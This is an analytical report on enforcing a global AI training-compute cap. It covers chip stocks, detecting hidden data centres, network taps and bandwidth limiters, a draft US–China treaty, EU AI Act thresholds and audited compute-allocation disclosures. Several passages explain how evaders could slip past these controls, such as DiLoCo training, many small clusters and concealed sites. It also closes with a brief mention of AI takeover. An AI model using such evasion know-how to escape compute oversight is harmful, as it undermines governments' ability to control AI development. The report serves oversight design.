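Retirement reduces the number, but late. Epoch AI assumes that a chip probably lasts between three and six years. At the present rate of growth, owners bought 60% of the stock in the past year and 84% in the past two, so few chips are near the end of their lives. If each chip lasts L years, the uncovered stock after t years is the starting stock multiplied by 1 − 1/g^(L − t). The table gives the results in millions of H100-equivalents:

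| Years after the feature arrives | Total ever sold | Uncovered share, no retirement | Uncovered stock, no retirement | Uncovered stock, six-year life | Uncovered stock, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| 1 | 125 | 40% | 50 | 49 | 42 |
| 2 | 313 | 16% | 50 | 49 | 30 |
| 3 | 781 | 6% | 50 | 47 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,953 | 3% | 50 | 42 | 0 |

The later totals are hard to believe. An H100 draws about one kilowatt, so nearly 2 billion H100-equivalents would draw about 2,000 gigawatts at that rate. Either chips will use much less power or sales will slow. If the stock grew by only 50% a year, about a fifth of it would still be uncovered after four years.

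The share of old chips in the total matters to a company that wants to train the largest possible model, because relying on them puts it further and further behind its rivals. Petrie and Aarne expect older chips to stop mattering in this sense after 2.7 to 3.9 years. An authority enforcing a fixed cap has to worry about the number of old chips, because an H100 will perform as many operations a second in 2030 as it did in 2023, even though 10,000 of them would be only 0.02% of 50 million.

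Lowering the cap makes the old chips matter more. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then over four years a cap that kept pace would fall by a factor of 81, while the uncovered stock would fall by a sixth under the six-year assumption.

Owners also retire chips for commercial reasons. An owner may replace a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity, and then sell the old one. An authority would have to see the old chip destroyed or learn who bought it before crossing it off the list.

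All this assumes the feature arrives now. If it arrived at the end of 2028, the early date for new silicon, the stock without it would be more than 300 million H100-equivalents at current growth. Someone who accepts premise 4 might conclude that a cap should wait, but the problem the cap has to solve would grow sixfold in the meantime.

### Which older chips firmware could reach

Firmware is the only on-chip feature that could be added to chips already sold. Recent sales growth helps because it has put most of the capacity in newer models. Nvidia's location software covers the H100 and its successors, but not the A100, the main model before it. Epoch AI's data show sales since 2022 of about 900,000 A100s, equivalent to 280,000 H100s, and about 120,000 A800s, a version for China. Together, these older chips make up only about 3% of the computing capacity Nvidia has sold since 2022.

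Running software on a chip is easier than locking the chip against its owner. Petrie's only evidence for the protections that a firmware licence needs was product literature on the H100, which is weak support for claims about a whole generation and weaker still for the A100. About 32,000 A100s, less than 4% of those sold since 2022, would match 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude legacy chips without built-in security from their analysis. They suggest that equipment outside the chip might cover accelerators that lack it, but leave open whether this would work in every case.

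Google and Amazon each specify their own accelerators and run most of the data centres that use them, so a government could order either company to develop and install an update. For Huawei's chips, the order would have to come from the Chinese government.

A government can punish a domestic company that refuses the update, and a seller can stop supplying a foreign buyer that refuses it, but only if they know the chips exist.

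### Looking for undeclared data centres

A search for undeclared chips usually has to start with the buildings that house them. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is often visible from above.

Around 100,000 H100-equivalents is an enormous amount of equipment. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The estimate is based partly on satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment, though Huawei had also disclosed information about the site. The case shows that outsiders can estimate the capacity of a very large data centre once they know about it, but finding one is harder.

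In Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of smaller sites, one with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual.

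A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building that are also common at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Its cooling units are of a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings, so satellite images show nothing distinctive.

The main test of this reasoning is a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings as data centres or not. It recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one was a small university cluster. The method can therefore fail below 10 megawatts, but four sites are too few to establish where it starts failing. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the threshold could be well below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

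Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. In a search, such errors matter as much as missed data centres. If the program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a hundred, a survey of a million of them would produce 10,000 false leads.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data centre draws power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility can easily notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have such loads. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw as much as 500 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, a data centre could also be mistaken for a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts and could blend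 in among the millions of commercial customers of American utilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts. The first estimate is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit every site in the first group within a year or two. Visiting the second group would be a large task even if every government cooperated. Both groups include only buildings already known to be data centres.

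Other sensors are of limited help. Aircraft and drones capture more detail than satellites, but still only of the outside of the building. The heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, where outsiders cannot observe it. Vibration and noise sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help to confirm a suspicion, perhaps about an underground facility, but not to search a country for unknown sites.

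Informants can reveal a site regardless of its cooling or power use. Someone has to buy the chips, install them, repair them and write the training code, and any of these people might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten expect informants to become less useful as well, because a smaller site employs fewer people and attracts less attention. They give no numbers, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A cluster of 1,000 chips might need only a few trusted staff, but frontier training also takes rare expertise, and an intelligence service could notice where the experts had gone.

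### Why the break is near 10 megawatts, not 10,000 chips

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents converts 10 megawatts into chips at about one kilowatt each, so it changes with the type of chip. Horinger's Huawei chips use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a site using them would reach 10 megawatts with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. Google's TPU v6e, which went on sale in 2024, has a rated power of about 410 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for the H100. If the site's other power use per H100-equivalent fell in proportion, 10 megawatts would support about 17,000.

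Satellites should therefore be able to detect a site full of Chinese chips at a lower computing capacity than a site full of American chips. This detection advantage shrinks as chips improve, and governance features in newer chips would then matter more, because the most efficient chips would have them.

Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less certain. An owner can weaken most of a site's outward signs, at some cost, and one who generates electricity on site may leave no utility record. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult but not impossible to conceal. They use sales figures to set a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. They think further work could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner. This limit covers only chips that public accounts leave unexplained, so a state could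 exceed it by misreporting some of its known chips.

They argue that separate methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. If satellites had a 50% chance of finding a site, and electricity records and informants each had a 30% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 75%. This is correct only if the methods fail independently. They probably would if the owner made no effort to hide the site, but a determined owner would try to defeat all three at once.

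The 10,000 figure has started to receive more confidence than it deserves. Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a short summary for an online forum, says a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The paper it summarizes is more cautious, because the figure comes from a single analysis that does not establish the smallest detectable site.

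### What a hidden site could train

No run strictly "needs" 10,000 chips, because a smaller cluster can do the same computation over a longer time. A better measure is how much a site could compute before anyone found it. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, which gives the following:

| H100s at the site | Power | Outward signs, without concealment | FLOP in one year |
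|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | very large cooling plant | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers on a small building | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | similar to a hospital or supermarket | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | none that stand out | 1.3 × 10^24 |

A container with 100 H100s could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days. No method described here would have a good chance of finding it from outside. Neither satellites nor new chips can solve the problem of hidden sites under a cap that low, so the authority would depend heavily on people who knew about the sites.

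A cap of 10^25 FLOP is a borderline case. A site with 10,000 H100s is large enough to detect by satellite but would reach the cap in 29 days, so the authority's best chance may be to find the site while the owner is still building it.

At 10^27, the same site would need between three and eight years, depending on how fast the chips work. At the slower rate the chips would probably wear out first, and at either rate the site would have to stay secret throughout. If there is a 10% chance each year that an informant reveals the site, the chance of discovery is 27% over three years and 57% over eight, compared with less than 1% over 29 days. A violator with 100,000 chips could finish ten times sooner, but would need a site ten times as large. The violator could instead use several smaller sites, which would be harder to spot, if developers can train across them efficiently.

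A government can search its domestic developers most thoroughly. It can demand their electricity records, fly over their buildings and protect employees who report a violation. When the buyer is in a third country, the exporter needs the host government's help for most of this. Other governments can use satellites and spies against a rival state, but they have no right to its utility records or airspace.

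The rival state also needs to hide only a small share of its accelerators. China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 26 days. If China accurately declared 99% of them and put those under inspection, the remaining 1% would still be more than 10,000, enough to break a cap of 10^25 FLOP in under a month. China would have even more reason to worry about the United States, because 10,000 H100-equivalents are a far smaller fraction of the US stock.

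Features in new chips do not reveal older chips that are already hidden, but control over new chips can stop the hidden stock from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an authority that tracked every new chip from the factory would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. This tracking requires serial numbers, inspectors at a few factories and a register, but not a meter in the chip.

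Every month without such a register makes that first search harder. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That one supplier therefore shipped roughly 22,000 a day, enough for more than two clusters of 10,000.

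## Checking known chips from outside the chip

If an authority already knows about a data centre, people and devices outside the chips can supply some information about where the chips are and what they compute. Premise 3 of the argument for waiting, that only functions in the chip can show these things, is therefore too strong. The authority can fairly easily establish how many chips the building holds and whether they are running, but it is much harder to show that the running chips are serving customers and not training a forbidden model.

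### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the possible methods into six layers, five of which work from outside the chip. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a state that distrusted one could fall back on the others. To verify a compute cap on its own, a layer would have to confirm that declared training runs matched their owners' descriptions, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody had a hidden data centre.

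| Layer | How it works | What it still needs | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Vetted designs, adoption by chipmakers, and a way to check finished chips against the designs | Violators could probably get around it; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, and software compares it with the declared work | Suitable taps, the software, and small computer clusters that both sides can guard | Violators could probably get around it; some versions fit existing chips |
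| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help show whether declared work explains all the activity | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, estimates of the power each job should use, and tests for faked records | Violators could probably get around it; some versions fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Legal protection and incentives | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
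| Interviews | Investigators question staff and look for inconsistencies | Access to the staff | Simple to start, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence with spies, intercepted signals and hacking | No new technology | Possible without the other state's consent, but hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues consider the sealed guarantee processors described earlier to be an advanced kind of network tap. Simpler taps would sit further from the chip, on the data centre's cables.

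The people-based layers could start first, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state. The technical layers might eventually be much harder to fool. Chip features are not clearly closer to being ready than outside devices, and some outside devices could work with chips already in use. Anyone who wants to wait for better technology therefore has little reason to wait for chip features in particular.

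### Counting chips and switching them off

Inspectors can count chips without new technology. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, they would have a register of each cluster's location, chip types, serial numbers and connections, which governments would update at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction, because someone might repair it.

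Cameras and seals can reveal whether anyone has moved or rewired the chips between visits. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites this way, with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

Checking chips is easier if they are in fewer places. Under the draft, data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move to secured sites, but their owners would keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

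If inspectors cannot determine what a site's chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. This works today but is expensive. At the price Scher and colleagues use, 10,000 H100s cost over $300 million, and the owner would earn nothing from them while they were off. An authority can therefore enforce a cap at any known site it has access to, and better verification technology mainly lets more of the site stay in use.

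### Limiting traffic between servers

Scher and Thiergart suggested slow links between groups of chips, which would exploit a difference between training a model and running it. To train a large model, a developer usually gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a different part of the data. At every step, each group calculates a gradient, a list of proposed adjustments to the model's weights. The groups must combine their gradients before the next step so that their copies remain identical. During inference, when the copies are only answering questions, each one takes in text and produces text without exchanging data with the others.

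Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated how much more traffic training needs than inference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one gradient is 1.34 terabytes. A group of chips that sends and receives that much every ten seconds needs about 270 gigabytes a second. For inference, they assume that each chip handles about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 chips needs only 1.4 megabytes a second, so training needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic. At 1 megabyte a second, sending a single gradient would take more than two weeks.

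They tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes.

They also tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for many steps before the servers combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitoring detected easily.

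A device could enforce the limit instead of only raising an alarm. Sending 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte a second would take about 28 hours, whereas the ordinary run moved its 10 terabytes in roughly an hour and a half, so the limit would have made the run about twenty times as long. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow training roughly a hundredfold, but the delay would shrink if developers learned to exchange results less often.

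The test was also limited to small models on four chips, and the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, where a dishonest operator could easily falsify the readings. A limit between groups does not restrict training inside one group. Seventy-two H100s would need between five and thirteen months to reach 10^24 FLOP, depending on how fast they ran, so this gap matters for the lowest caps but hardly at all for a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

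Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks. These may be good enough for a domestic regulator, which can prosecute a company for false readings. A limiter on a rival state's chips would have to be a separate device that inspectors could guard. The engineering firm Amodo had built a hardware prototype by mid-2026.

### Re-running a sample of the work

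A bandwidth limit depends on how much data chips exchange, while a network tap can help show what the data is. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, proposes a system of taps for two rival states that distrust each other completely. One state owns the data centre and the other, the verifier, wants to know what its chips are doing. The system would work as follows:

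1. A tap on the cable into a group of servers copies all the traffic and computes a hash of each slice. It does not interpret the content.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so both states receive and store the same hashes. The owner recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The owner keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, along with a list of what each part was for.
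4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
5. The owner gives those computers the matching traffic and the details they need to repeat the work, such as the model's weights and the software version.
6. At least three computer systems, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes. Each repeats the computation and checks whether the work was permitted.
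7. The systems compare their answers. If they agree, a minimal result leaves through a fibre that both states can watch.

An owner who cannot produce traffic that matches a hash fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the owner may have lied or the equipment may be faulty, so the states investigate. If the three systems disagree, the states also investigate, and no result leaves the building.

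Random sampling keeps the number of checks small, as in Shavit's scheme. For a 95% chance of catching a violation, the verifier needs about 300 checks if 1% of records are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are, however large the data centre is.

Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s performs one 10^24 FLOP run in a year and describes it as customer traffic. The run would be about 0.08% of the year's computation. If it made up the same share of the records, about 3,800 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it. Sampling could therefore catch runs as small as the lowest cap, provided that the work leaves records.

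The tap might miss some work. Training inside one group of servers may send very little past it, and someone could try to get data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya suggests shielding and jamming these channels, and comparing the recorded work with what the machines could have done in the time. The verifier could also request random pieces of data that the servers should be holding in memory and time the replies, since fetching the data from elsewhere takes longer.

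### Why the two states need not trust the same chip

A processor that both states trusted would make all this simpler, but Cankaya doubts that anyone can build one soon. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

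In Cankaya's solution, each state trusts its own computers and compares their outputs. The only parts that both states have to trust are simple ones such as glass fibre splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures. Inspectors can examine a splitter under a microscope, and it contains no circuits that could hide a backdoor.

The system can use untrusted AI chips to repeat the heavy computations. A small trusted device gives the chip the inputs but not the answer the owner claimed, so a sabotaged chip could not copy that answer. The device then compares the chip's answer with the claimed one. If this works, it removes one of the main obstacles to flexHEGs, the need for both states to trust the same sealed processor.

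The system is still a design, and Cankaya published it partly so that experts could point out mistakes. It needs a filter that strips hidden messages from network traffic, and nobody has yet built one in the form a treaty would need. It is also unclear how to install and power the devices securely, or how the two states would tell cheating from a malfunction. No test has confirmed that the equipment can meet Cankaya's targets of costing less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and taking weeks or months to deploy.

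### How much training could slip through

Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, judged which measures governments could implement securely with a year's lead time:

| Measure | Feasible with a year's lead time? |
|---|---|
| Removing the fast cables between server racks | Yes |
| Limiting bandwidth | Yes |
| Re-running a sample of outputs | Probably, though perhaps not accurately enough to leave less than 1% of traffic for hidden messages |
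| Wiping the servers' memory regularly | Maybe impractical, since it must erase more than 99.99% of a rack's memory |
| Showing that declared work accounts for most of the computation or memory | Probably, but nobody has demonstrated a robust version |

The post's table sets the bandwidth limit at 100 kilobits a second, but the text says 100 kilobytes, which is eight times as much. The larger figure is probably intended, because Clymer estimates that a rack of about 100 H100-equivalents serving customers takes in 20 kilobytes a second, more than 100 kilobits would allow. Even 100 kilobytes a second is well below the 1.4 megabytes a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate for 72 chips working at high speed, so the limit could interfere with the busiest servers.

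Clymer doubted that the existing prototypes would slow AI development much, mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts is inference, which a bandwidth limit allows. A developer with about 5% of its chips at a hidden site might adjust the model's weights there and use its declared chips to produce the attempts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether their limit would stop reinforcement learning.

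Clymer thought that any one of three stronger measures would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- showing that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory
- wiping the memory every few minutes
- re-running outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden messages

Clymer guessed that developers would need at least a year to find a way around such a measure, or less if AI systems did the research. In a later note, Clymer was more hopeful that governments could develop these measures at short notice, and expected prototypes of some within months.

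Accounting for 95% of the work may be enough to disrupt a developer's training but not to enforce a strict cap. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the other 5% equals 5,000 chips working full time. At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in six days, 10^25 in 58 days and 10^27 in about 16 years. Power meters have the same problem, because small errors add up to a lot of computation at a large site. Power meters could work well for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but at 10^24 they would mostly help inspectors decide where to look more closely.

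### MIRI's draft agreement on its first day

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses most of these methods to enforce its cap of 10^24 FLOP and to keep clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in monitored sites. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Each country could veto the technical body's decisions.

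MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a gap in the original definition of a cluster. An evader could spread a training run over thousands of small groups of chips, each below the limit, and connect them over the internet. MIRI therefore expanded the definition to include any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

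The memory limit most affects chips with a lot of memory for their speed. About 51 A100s have the computing capacity of 16 H100s, but if each has 80 gigabytes, their combined memory is over 4,000 gigabytes, and the limit would allow only 16 of them outside a monitored site. Based on a simulation, MIRI estimates that the limit would nearly double an evader's costs and that the evader would need five times as many groups of chips. The evader would then have tens of thousands of groups, each needing visits from technicians who might report it.

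Suppose the United States and China put the draft into force tomorrow. On the first day, every owner of a cluster above the limit would have to report it. Inspectors would go to all sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and make sure that nobody took chips away, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. Training above the cap would have to stop. Sites could continue to run existing models if inspectors could verify that they were doing nothing else, and would otherwise have to switch off. The authorities would have longer to find smaller clusters:

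| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Monitoring begins by | Time for the smallest cluster to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time for the largest cluster to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | day 1 | 1.2 days | under 3 hours, with 100,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 to 100 | year 2 | 2 years | 117 days |

These times use MIRI's faster rate of computation. The deadlines suit the smallest cluster in each group but are too late for the largest. A cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents could break the cap several times before day 10. This gap is more serious if a rival state runs the cluster than if a domestic developer does, because the developer would risk prosecution. The main text of the draft sets a single deadline of 120 days for all clusters. That would be better for small clusters but is also far too late for a cluster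 of 9,000.

The first day would also depend on preparation. Scher and colleagues expect governments to have already located clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, trained inspectors, and obtained cameras and bandwidth limiters. Without this work, many sites would have to switch off at first.

Staffing would be another problem. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all times would take eight or nine inspectors per site, each working 40-hour weeks. The 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts estimated earlier would need about 2,800 to 11,000 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. Some of those data centres may hold few AI chips, but companies have built more since the estimate. Two people also could not properly watch a very large site.

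### What the agreement would cost

Each country would have to let its rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres. To train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show officials its code and training data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Either country could therefore block the other's medium-sized training runs.

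The agreement would also expose secrets. Inspectors could not remove storage devices or data, but the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. That would include each cluster's location, which could help an enemy choose targets in a war. Cankaya's system would reveal much less about the work itself, because only hashes and short results would leave the building.

Training would be affected most. Developers could still serve customers with existing models but could no longer train models above the cap. Experiments would suffer too, since many need fast connections between servers. Bandwidth limits might also obstruct other work on AI chips, such as weather simulation, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider this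 better than a 10% risk of human extinction. Someone who thought the risk was much lower could reasonably reject the agreement.

Under a higher cap, such as 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could ignore all but very large clusters, and most training and experiments could continue.

### Objections and replies

Intelligence agencies and armed forces may refuse to admit foreign inspectors, so the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that this exception could seem unfair. It would also give inspectors less physical access to the sites where a rival would most expect a secret project.

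Critics can also object that retrofitting the world's data centres would take too long. Cankaya suggests one monitored perimeter for every few hundred accelerators. If each perimeter covered 300 H100-equivalents, the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 would need about 170,000 taps. This is a lot of equipment to make and install, but far less than a new device for every chip. Authorities could begin with the largest sites, and disconnecting the cables between racks would require no new equipment.

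The security of these devices is mostly untested, and a state could build a copy of the system and practise attacks on it in secret. Cankaya replies that a cheating state would have to defeat several independent checks every time to stay undetected, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. This argument is sound if the checks are independent and the other state responds when one fails. Until experts have attacked working versions, a treaty would be safer relying on physical inspection and switching chips off.

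None of this helps if a state refuses access. The draft allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites in each country every year, but the council must approve each one by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. The other country would then have only its own intelligence and penalties ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

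Chip features would solve only part of this problem. A state that expels inspectors can also refuse new firmware. Chips that need regular licences from abroad would eventually stop working without them, but a state that expected a confrontation would probably avoid buying such chips. An exporter could more easily impose inspections or network taps on a foreign company that wants more chips, provided the host government lets the inspectors in.

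## Developers' own records and outside audits

A company can't easily refuse inspection by its own government, whereas a state can turn foreign inspectors away. Developers also have commercial reasons to record how they use their chips, because chips are expensive to buy or rent. If auditors could confirm those records, a cap on domestic developers might need no new equipment in or around the chips.

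### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act already requires developers to estimate their training compute. Developers may exceed its threshold of 10^25 FLOP but take on duties when they do, so experience with the Act can show whether their estimates are reliable but not whether they would obey a cap.

The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) introduces guidelines that explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act but are not legally binding. Under them, a developer can estimate its compute from the number of chips and their running time, peak speed and utilisation, as in the earlier tables. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. The developer can also estimate compute from the model itself, since for many language models training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights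 and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

An auditor could check one method against the other. Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. That training would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 4.2 million H100-hours. If the developer's cloud bills for the period show 10 million hours, it has to explain the other 5.8 million, which it may have used for something legitimate, such as serving customers.

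The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. That is good enough for a reporting duty, but a developer that reported 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 10^25. To rule out any run above 10^25 FLOP, an authority would have to set the limit on reported figures about a quarter lower.

The guidelines also specify which computation counts. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude failed experiments and safety tests. They also exclude the training of a large model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one, and Aguirre's wider definition would close that gap.

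Timing is a bigger problem. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or after it learns that the model will. The guidelines expect developers to estimate training compute before the main training run, so notice may come early. But 100,000 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in three days, and a notice two weeks later would come too late to stop the run. A cap would have to require notice, and probably permission, before training began.

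Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. If it thought it had a 50% chance of being caught, the fine alone would deter it only from violations worth less than €300 million. If it also had to withdraw the model and lost everything it had gained, that threshold would rise to €600 million. A leading model could easily be worth more, so a compute cap would probably need heavier penalties.

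Executive Order 14110, now revoked, imposed a comparable reporting duty in the United States.

### Accounting for all of a company's compute

An EU notification covers one model, so it does not show what the developer did with its other chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that each developer regularly report how much of its total computation went to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the report. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI (it calls this "pacing").

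*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could keep these records. It would log every job on its chips, including the chip type, the chip-hours, the time and who started it. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs that the job started. For jobs that run a finished model, it would include the model and the number of tokens. The company would also keep transcripts, except where it has promised customers not to retain their data.

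The company would then convert its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs. Anything that helps make models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Chips that are broken, in reserve or not yet in use count as idle.

Lifland says auditors have to confirm that the company used its visible compute as it claimed and that it has no hidden compute. Both checks depend on the company's total compute. For example, 100,000 H100s provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks, so a company's logged jobs and idle time should add up to that figure. If the logs show 30 million chip-hours of jobs and the company says 7% of its capacity was idle, about 1.2 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. That is equivalent to 3,700 chips working full time, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about 11 weeks.

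The auditors also have to check the idle chips. If the 7,000 chips in this example were secretly training a model, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in 41 days. The chip count has to come from someone other than the company. Otherwise the company could leave both the chips and their work out of its records, and the totals would still match.

The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditors could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classified as non-capabilities research, chosen in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute actually went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the share were 1%, the chance would be 26% for one report but over 99% for a year of reports. Readers could identify such a project only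 if its published description were honest enough for them to recognise it as capabilities work.

### Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 20%

Dean and Larsen want governments or companies to use these disclosures to limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities work. Their example compares a company's compute before and after such a limit:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
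| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together show the fall from 66% to 20%. (The 1% is the stated total of 20% minus 19%.) The company keeps all its chips and uses most of the freed capacity to serve customers, so the limit would cost it less than switching chips off.

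This caps a share of compute, not the size of a training run. With 100,000 H100s, the company would have 20,000 left for capabilities work. A single run using all 20,000 would pass 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks but need four years to reach 10^27. The limit would also loosen as the company bought chips. If its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, like the world's, 20% of the stock would provide more compute than the original 66% after about 16 months.

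In the blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

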